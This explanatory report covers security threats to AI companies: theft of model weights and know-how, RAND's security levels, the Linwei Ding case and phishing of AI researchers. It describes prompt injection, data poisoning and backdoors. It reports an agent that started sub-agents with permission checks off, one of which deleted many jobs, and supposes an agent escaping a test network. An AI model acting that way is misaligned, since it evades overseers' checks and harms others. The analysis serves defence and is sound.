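# Security breaches of AI systems and their consequences for national security

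## What counts as a breach of an AI system?

A breach of an AI system is an incident in which someone copies, reads, alters or disables part of the system without its owner's permission. The system includes the model that answers users' questions, the data from which developers built the model, the servers that run it, the software around it and its users' accounts. Most methods that work against a bank or a hospital also work against an AI developer, so much of the subject is ordinary computer security. The rest arises because a developer's largest investment ends up in a file that a thief can copy, and because a model's behaviour depends on data and text that outsiders can sometimes supply.

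Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, also pointed to growing concern that the risks from future models may become significant for national security. That concern centres on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) write in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide for the Japan AI Safety Institute, that AI is becoming part of critical infrastructure (services such as power, water, health care and payments, whose failure would endanger a country's safety or economy), and that a security failure there could threaten the public directly.

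### What an AI company holds

A modern AI model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers run enormous quantities of text or images through the model and adjust the weights step by step to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model themselves, without the developer's usage rules or monitoring.

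RAND treats weights as the central asset because running a stolen model costs much less than training one. Producing a leading model takes data, technique and a great deal of computing power, with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only the computing power to generate answers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, equivalent to about 750 words), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which makes their transfer a little easier to notice. An open-weight model has no secret copy to steal because its developer has published the weights for anyone to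 download, but an attacker can still tamper with the copies that people use.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how, apart from the weights, that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category new ways of cleaning data, methods of refining a model after its main training, and techniques that make a finished model run faster. Some insights need tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences that an employee can memorize and take out of the building. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief a working model at once, a stolen insight cannot be run, but a recipient with chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model they train afterwards.

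The remaining assets look more like what any large internet company guards:

- Training data is partly public, because developers scrape much of it from the web or buy it from commercial aggregators. It may also contain private records, and Kiribuchi and colleagues describe attacks that retrieve memorised training examples from a model's outputs.
- Users' conversations hold whatever people typed or pasted, such as contracts, source code or medical questions.
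- Access credentials are passwords and keys. An API key, for instance, lets a program use a model on a customer's account and at the customer's expense.
- Computing power is the stock of specialised chips that trains and runs the models. An intruder can put it to their own use or tie it up so that nobody else can.

### What a victim can lose

Security specialists divide losses into those of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches someone who should not have it, as when an employee copies a model's weights and sells them. Integrity is lost when someone tampers with data or a system's behaviour. For example, an outsider might slip false documents into a training set, causing the model to give wrong answers later. Availability is lost when legitimate users cannot use the service, for example because an attacker has flooded the model with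 inputs that consume as much computation as possible.

Kiribuchi and colleagues used this scheme to match eleven types of attack to eleven kinds of damage. They put leaks of the model, its training data and its users' inputs under confidentiality, malfunction under integrity, and wasted computation under availability. A compromise of the wider system around the model can cause all three kinds of damage. The name of an attack is not enough to identify the loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse in its index of attacks.

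These guides cover different parts of the field. Kiribuchi and colleagues leave out conventional intrusions, including the theft of a model by someone who breaks into a network. RAND covers that theft but not attacks on integrity or availability. A developer could follow either guide closely and remain exposed to what the other describes, so citing one of them does not prove good security. Some breaches require no AI technique. For example, if a chat service leaves its stored conversations open to the internet, anyone who finds the address can read them.

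### How attackers do it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and a rival can distil a model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights, whereas Kiribuchi and colleagues use the word only for developers who have the right to do it, and call unauthorised copying through queries "model extraction". A rival may do this through a paid account without breaking into any system, though many providers forbid it in their terms of service.

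Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Developers gather much of that data from public sources, so an attacker may not need to enter the developer's network.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Poisoned data or direct tampering with the weights can create one. Ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because the testers do not know the trigger.

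Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, to make it follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model takes in instructions and other material as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The attacker can type the text directly or hide it in a web page or email that the model processes for someone else. The damage can be greater with an AI agent, a model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal, because it can act on the text by sending messages or deleting files.

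In a supply-chain breach, an attacker reaches the victim through a supplier, contractor or software component. AI developers rely on outside cloud hosts, data contractors and freely available code, so one corrupted component can reach many developers at once. The corrupted component can also be a model, since an attacker can distribute a model file that contains malicious code.

Attackers combine these methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack that security staff at frontier companies regard as an emerging risk, in which an adversary poisons training data so that the finished model reveals its developer's insights when triggered. This attack compromises the model's integrity in order to breach confidentiality.

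### AI as target, tool and intruder

*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa et al., 2025), a survey from the Japanese laboratory KDDI Research, distinguishes between harm from attacks on AI and harm from malicious users misusing an AI that is working properly. In the first case someone breaches an AI system, while in the second people use AI to breach something else.

Agents make a third kind of breach possible, AI as intruder, in which an AI agent breaks into a system that its operators did not authorise it to enter. Suppose a company gives an agent a security exercise on a closed network, and the agent finds a way out and enters a stranger's server. This breach happens without anyone attacking the company or directing the agent at the victim.

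News coverage often groups these incidents together, which leads readers to misjudge the stakes. If criminals use a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the recipients are harmed, but the weights stay with the developer, which can close the account. If a thief copies the weights, the developer has no account to close, and misuse can continue for as long as the copy exists. If an agent breaks into another firm, its developer may have lost no secrets, but the incident raises the question of whether it controls its own product. A long list of chatbot-assisted frauds is therefore no evidence that a foreign state holds a stolen frontier model. These incidents also require different defences. Securing the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model, and it does little to keep an agent inside its test environment.

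One incident can involve AI systems in more than one role, such as intruder, target or tool. When an AI agent breaks into another AI company, the agent is the intruder and the company's systems are the target. When a thief steals a model and uses it to attack a power company, the model is first a target and then a tool. It is therefore safer to classify each step than the whole incident.

### RAND's five levels

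The common scale for attacks on AI systems, and for theft in particular, is the one RAND published in 2024. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the class with the same number. The table gives the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused unchanged in 2026.

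| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Who this includes | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
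| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
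| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so a single country can appear in more than one of them. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. OC3 includes both insiders and criminal gangs, although an insider has little money and already has access. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

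Each level keeps the measures of the levels below and adds its own. SL1 is basic practice, such as multifactor authentication and access logs. At SL2, a developer keeps weights only on servers and brings in outside reviewers. SL3 guards against possible attackers on the staff by limiting access to the weights to a few people, who work through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. At SL5, the weights have protection equivalent to that for top-secret US intelligence and stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5.

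The upper levels of the scale are less well supported than the lower ones. RAND drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND writes that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of the corresponding class, but says only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. RAND also offers the measures as benchmarks, not as a compliance regime, so a statement that a developer has reached SL3 is a judgement. Even an otherwise complete defence can fail if one copy of the weights is forgotten and poorly guarded.

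Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the scale to algorithmic insights in 2026. They kept the five classes of attacker but gave each asset its own set of levels, "WSL" for weights and "ISL" for insights, because a company may reasonably protect the two differently. It could aim for level 4 on its weights and stay at level 2 on its insights, so a security level means little unless the asset is specified. Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are also held in documents, messages and people's memories, and the experts the team consulted ranked human sources as the top threat.

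## Have the weights of a leading model been stolen?

Nobody has shown publicly that hackers or a foreign state copied the complete weights of a frontier model that its developer was keeping secret. But in 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second.

RAND based that count on press reports about two models. In March 2023, The Verge reported that Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that a news headline described as nearing GPT-4's performance. RAND's "arguably" probably refers to Mistral's model, which by that description was close to the frontier but had not reached it.

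Both cases count as leaks. A leak can start with someone who has permission to hold the file, so neither case shows that hackers defeated a developer's defences. The leaks are irreversible because a developer can ask websites to take a file down but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, and nobody can reliably count those copies. Harm is also hard to trace, since a model running on a private machine sends no logs to its developer. RAND cites the two leaks without attributing any particular damage to them. Someone also took incomplete models from Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms.

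### Stolen access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders used a restricted frontier model, but no one has shown that they obtained its weights. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected organisations because it could find flaws in software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg News reported that a few members of a private channel on the chat service Discord had gained access on the day of the announcement. They had reportedly used details from a data breach at Mercor, a contractor to AI companies.

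Anthropic described an April incident in a risk report published on 14 August. The report covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the incident. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The company said that nobody had accessed any weights and that no customer data had been exposed.

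The dates and the link to a supplier suggest that Bloomberg and Anthropic were describing the same episode, although Bloomberg's account centres on Discord users and Anthropic's on contractors. Only Anthropic has said that the weights were safe. This is plausible, because the weights stay on the server when someone uses a model through an API key. The contractors' access also ran through the supplier's environment, not the service that Anthropic's customers use.

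Access to a model is harder to contain than its weights because many more people need it than need to read the weights. According to rud.is, roughly 50,000 people at outside firms, vetted only by those firms, gave feedback on Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic responded within 90 minutes of finding out, but the key had already worked for about two weeks. An intruder with that much time on a server that held the weights could have copied a very large model, even over a slow connection.

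### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to transfer a model's weights is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. If each of a model's 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up one byte, the file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second transfers it in 8,400 seconds, or 2.3 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes just under ten days.

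Some models are probably several times larger. The Financial Times reported industry estimates that Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters. The table compares the two sizes.

| Speed of outgoing connection | 1.05 trillion parameters | 8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.3 hours | 18 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 23 hours | 7.4 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.7 days | 74 days |
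| 1 megabit per second | 97 days | 2 years |

These times assume one byte per parameter and an uninterrupted transfer. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double them. A thief could halve them by rounding each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality. Someone with physical access to the machines may not need the network, because a pocket-sized drive can hold more than a terabyte.

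The calculation covers only the last step of a theft. The thief must first reach a machine that holds the weights and gain permission to read them, then stay unnoticed while the data leaves. But it shows that size alone protects a model poorly, because weights that took months of computing to produce can be copied out overnight.

### Defences that change the calculation

RAND recommends physically limiting the bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world, so that copying the weights out takes longer. Such limits are practical for a language model because its answers are small. If a token of text takes up about four bytes, 1.05 terabytes equals 260 billion tokens of answers. A developer can therefore set a cap that lets the answers through but makes a theft take weeks or months. A cap built into hardware is safer than a software setting, which an intruder who has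 taken over the server might change.

The extra time helps only if someone notices the theft, and an incident in Anthropic's August report, described by rud.is, gives some reason to doubt that someone would. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other computing jobs, which led Anthropic to discover them. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines. The incident shows that activity on sensitive machines can go unnoticed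 until something breaks, and copying a file would not break anything. However, the gap was in the monitoring of AI agents, so the incident does not show that a large transfer of weights would also go unnoticed.

Monitoring and limits on outgoing data are more effective when there are few copies of the weights. If ten groups of servers each hold a full copy and can each send out 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in about a day instead of ten. Each copy must also be configured correctly and guarded separately. RAND's urgent recommendations included centralising the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people who may access them.

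Protected hardware instead makes stolen data useless. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted even while a processor uses them, so a thief who copies the machine's memory can't read them without the key. RAND found strong agreement in the industry that developers should adopt it, but judged it harder to implement than the other urgent measures. For the longer term, RAND proposes new hardware that would store the weights and release only the model's answers. Security engineers already use comparable devices, called hardware security modules, to work with secret keys without revealing them.

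RAND's other urgent measures include realistic attack exercises by outside specialists and programmes to detect disloyal staff. In 2024 it judged that developers could carry out most of its urgent measures within about a year, but that frontier companies had not yet done so comprehensively. It expected the more advanced defences to take perhaps five years.

### The 38 routes to a model's weights

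A developer needs several kinds of defence because attackers can try to steal the weights in many ways. RAND identified 38 methods and sorted them into nine types.

| Type of route | Number | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software, including flaws that its maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords, using exposed keys, or extending access already gained |
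| Undermining access control | 4 | Using flaws or planted weaknesses in the systems that decide who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding faulty settings, less protected copies or weaker ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software, corrupting its components, making a model run code, or imitating the model through its outputs |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching isolated networks, reading signals that equipment gives off, or eavesdropping |
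| Physical access | 7 | Planting devices, evading guards, defeating protected hardware, or seizing a site by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through suppliers of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing staff, placing an agent in a job, or putting pressure on the organisation |

Only five of the 38 routes are specific to AI. The rest would work equally well against a bank or a weapons manufacturer, and RAND found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of them. It listed a route if it found such evidence, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks that remain secret. A route did not need to have been used to steal weights. The list therefore shows what attackers can do to computer systems in general, but is little evidence of how often anyone has tried to steal a model.

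RAND then asked its experts to score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each route would be for each of its five classes of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). For example, according to RAND's announcement of the study (2024), an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have a more than 80 percent chance.

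Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for amateurs, individual professionals and criminal groups but higher for at least one of the two classes of state operation. A developer that has held off criminals for years has therefore learned little about how well it would withstand a determined state. However, some tools once associated with spies are now cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

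The scores measure whether one operation could use a route to get closer to the weights. They are not the odds of losing a model, because a complete theft may require several such steps. They also apply to an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1, so they overstate the danger to a company with better defences. Repeated attempts raise the attackers' chance of success. If a single attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would give an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Leading states have the resources to repeat their attempts, and RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

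The judgements come from a fairly small group of 32 people whom RAND interviewed. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight senior security staff, and six others worked on information security for national security agencies. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes each score as a rough centre of opinion, reached through several rounds of feedback and workshops. It discarded estimates that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done.

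The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking (the first four types in the table), but their views varied widely on physical intrusion, supply chains, human spies and access to isolated networks. They agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so the estimates are least certain for the attackers who matter most to national security. Most experts accepted that nobody really knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. They broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger and that companies should make a serious effort to reduce it.

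RAND scored the routes for stealing model weights based on conditions in 2024, and warned that some could become much easier or harder. More recent evidence is about the people defending the weights.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, but not leading state-sponsored hackers. A Reuters account of the story, carried by Daily Sabah, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and said Reuters could not independently verify it.

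Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security practices. Rosen told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what a company needs against a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

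According to The Straits Times article *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, Anthropic disputed the basis of the rating, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. Anthropic also said it limits what it publishes about its security controls to avoid helping attackers. RAND did not respond to Reuters. According to a summary of the *Financial Times* by the Greek business site newmoney, OpenAI said that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including its own most advanced AI systems.

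Anthropic's objection is serious. An assessor who cannot inspect a company's systems may rate it too low by missing defences that the company keeps secret, or too high by missing a forgotten copy of the weights or a badly configured server. Lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain without showing whether it is too low or too high. The rating is also a judgement about resistance to attack and, as newmoney points out, not a finding that anyone has stolen a model.

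Anthropic's August report supports part of the criticism. According to rud.is, Anthropic says its protections are meant to withstand cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher standard.

Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level", its own scale, which is easily confused with RAND's SL3. The two levels overlap, but SL3 covers insiders and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its claim. "At or just below SL3" is therefore a believable description of Anthropic, even if the assessors who gave it never saw the company's systems. Anthropic's admission is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because it is a rival's statement about the whole industry rather than OpenAI's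 statement about itself.

The August report also shows that Anthropic uses several of the defences RAND recommended. It lists ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, a rule that two people must approve access, physical security keys for staff, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Other controls let machines run only approved software and divide the network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and did not say which six. Outsiders can therefore see what kinds of defence the company has, but not how low the bandwidth limit is or which systems it covers, and the time a theft would take depends on both.

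According to Gupta, Rosen told the Financial Times that to move to a higher level, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Isolated systems, for example, are harder for researchers to use.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder. rud.is summarises three reasons from the August report. First, the company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Second, models are improving faster than defences, so companies may become unable to reliably stop sophisticated attacks. Third, as developers check their customers more closely and make distillation harder, misuse through an ordinary account becomes more difficult, which makes stealing the weights comparatively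 more attractive.

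## What have insiders and hackers taken from AI companies besides weights?

The defences described so far protect a model's weights, which are one very large file, but AI companies also keep designs, code and know-how in ordinary documents that many employees can open. In the best-documented theft of such material, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than a thousand internal files about the machines on which Google trains its models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The judge later overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. Both Ding and the government are appealing.

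### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* announced expanded charges in February 2025, which sorted the trade secrets he took into seven categories. The secrets included designs for Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and for its systems of graphics processors, the other main kind of AI chip. Ding also took details of the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and of a networking card Google designed to move data quickly between machines.

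These files would help a company build computers for training its own models. Their value was partly commercial. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains.

Published figures for the size of Ding's theft vary because they measure different things. The government said Ding transferred 1,255 documents totaling an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Only 105 documents formed the core of the criminal case, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*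 cites more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets, probably meaning those 105 documents.

### How he went unnoticed for a year

Ding uploaded files to his personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the original indictment as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors said he disguised the transfers to avoid Google's security systems. The pace may also have helped him avoid detection, because 1,255 documents over 346 days averaged fewer than four a day, which is hard to distinguish from an engineer's normal reading.

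A cap on outgoing data, one of the main defences for weights, would have done almost nothing to stop the 14,000 pages from being taken. At a generous estimate of 100 kilobytes a page, they come to 1.4 gigabytes. A connection limited to 10 megabits per second could send them in about 19 minutes, whereas the weights of a very large model would take more than a week.

Around June 2022, Ding was also discussing a post as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either the discussions or the company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They also alleged that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at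 the office.

Google detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. By then it was apparently too late to keep the files inside the company. Ding resigned in December 2023, seven months after his last upload. Less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer while Google was closing in on him, according to Courthouse News.

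### Why the espionage convictions fell

Ding faced four counts of trade secret theft when he was arrested in March 2024 (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). An expanded indictment in February 2025 raised this to fourteen counts, with one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each espionage count carries up to 15 years and a $5 million fine.

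To convict Ding of espionage, the jury had to find that he had stolen trade secrets and that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government or one of its "instrumentalities", such as an organisation it controls. A plan to enrich himself or a private Chinese company would not be enough.

The Justice Department pointed to several pieces of evidence for this extra element. Ding cited China's national AI policies in presentations to investors. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of China's programmes to encourage skilled people to bring their expertise to the country. He wrote in his application that he would help China develop computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The department also said that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

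The government charged Ding with a theft that ran from May 2022 to April 2023, but the evidence of his plans to work with state bodies came from September and October 2023. At a hearing after the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer his earlier intent from his later conduct.

According to Courthouse News, prosecutors argued that a reasonable jury could find that by May 2022 Ding had already conceived his plan to work with the Chinese state. They also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime, so the theft and the evidence of intent would overlap in time. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April 2023, and that the government had never told the jury Ding committed a theft in December. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

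On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The Next Web attributes the ruling to the distinction between Chinese companies, with which Ding had connections, and the Chinese state. That explanation is incomplete because, in the passage of the order that Mint quotes, Chhabria limits his finding to what Ding knew or intended from May 2022 to April 2023. The ruling therefore leaves open whether, by the end of 2023, Ding hoped to help the Chinese state.

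In an earlier case, *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the defendant took turbine designs from his US employer and launched two businesses in China, according to the summary in the Federal Reporter. He sought money from Chinese local governments, explained how the ventures fitted national policy, and sent the trade secrets to his partner. The appeals court found this sufficient to prove that he intended to benefit a foreign government or instrumentality. Ding invoked national policy in a way that looks similar, but his prosecutors did not tie this to the months when he copied the files.

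It is also unclear whether anyone in China received the files. Fondo told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This is a defence lawyer's claim, but the Justice Department's own summary of the trial evidence mentions uploads, a download and pitches to investors, but no handover. The most damaging document, which Ding circulated in November 2023, said that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. It is good evidence of what he promised investors, but weaker evidence that he had started work on it.

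### A short sentence, then sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit reports that the standard range was zero to six months, and that the judge exceeded it because it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

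The range is low for technology that the Justice Department had described as among the most advanced in the world. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, so a range starting at zero suggests that the court found little loss it could measure. Measured loss is a poor guide to what the designs would be worth to a rival, but a low figure weakens the deterrent effect of prison.

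The FBI had called the January verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. That conviction now depends on a Justice Department appeal, while Ding is appealing his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of US trade secrets since 5 January 2023. This finding does not contradict the acquittal, because it concerns theft and does not mention any benefit to the Chinese government.

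The case against the other four companies is more disputed. The State Department said that MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The department sanctioned MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and is seeking to have the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

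### Phishing aimed at AI experts

Outsiders have tried to reach the same kind of information through researchers' computers. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint identified a phishing campaign against US AI experts in companies, universities and government, including OpenAI employees. The emails carried SugarGh0st, a malicious program that gives an attacker remote control of an infected Windows computer. Security researchers at Cisco Talos first documented the program in 2023, in attacks on other targets.

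Security researchers have linked SugarGh0st to China and call the group behind the 2024 campaign SweetSpecter. The group apparently wanted non-public information about AI. Its choice of targets supports that reading, but the campaign does not prove that the attackers obtained any company's secrets.

Targeting researchers also makes sense for someone who wants know-how. A researcher's laptop is unlikely to hold the full weights of a frontier model, but it may well hold design documents, code and messages in which colleagues explain what worked.

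### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain a company's algorithmic insights, compared with the 38 that RAND had listed for weights. The difference means little because one route can be far easier than another, so the kind of route that experts considered most practical is more informative.

The experts rated human intelligence, such as recruiting or deceiving staff, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They gave similar ratings to exploiting other weaknesses in a company's people and procedures, but they rated some routes to the weights as barely feasible for anyone except states. An amateur who couldn't break into a guarded server might still learn something useful by talking to an employee at a conference.

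Such an employee need not be disloyal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations, conference presentations and social events as major risks, and say that technical controls alone cannot deal with them. Software that blocks large uploads cannot stop someone from describing an idea over dinner. Ding's method was more laborious because chip designs and system software run to thousands of pages, which nobody could memorise.

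RAND's main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, staff and computer systems so that each person sees only what their work requires. If one team develops a better way to clean training data, another develops a better way to refine the finished model, and neither can read the other's files, an attacker who recruits one engineer gets only one of the two methods. Compartments also reduce the number of laptops and accounts that hold any one insight. They could have limited how many documents Ding was able to open, but would not have stopped him from copying the ones he needed for his job.

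A company that wants to protect its insights needs to guard its weights at least as strictly, because an attacker who obtains the weights can work out some of the techniques that produced them. RAND therefore assumes suitable protection for the weights in its insight levels and adds further measures.

### What stricter protection would cost researchers

The first two of RAND's five levels for insights, ISL1 and ISL2, consist mostly of good practice that frontier developers may already follow, and place little burden on daily work. Compartments begin at ISL2 and become stricter with each level. ISL3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders, adds these measures:

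- formal rules that classify information by sensitivity
- a programme to detect staff who may be stealing or leaking
- internal networks divided into separate parts
- checks on suppliers.

RAND thinks a company could probably do all this and still look like an ordinary one. That is less true of ISL4 and ISL5, which are meant to stop states. Researchers might have to work in isolated facilities, shielded so that nobody outside can pick up signals from the equipment. They might also need vetting to government standards and face limits on where they travel and who they communicate with.

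These rules would hinder research more than strict protection for weights would. A company can lock weights inside a few servers and let most staff work as before, but researchers make progress by discussing ideas, criticising them and combining them with other people's. Compartments that keep ideas from spies also keep them from colleagues who might have improved them or found mistakes. The insights are worth protecting partly because they speed up progress, so a company that slows its own research to protect them could lose some of its lead.

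Some of the measures may be impossible without government help. Secure buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks also take a long time to set up. RAND therefore advises companies that may one day need the higher levels to start planning now, even if they are years from adopting them.

### How far to trust RAND's framework

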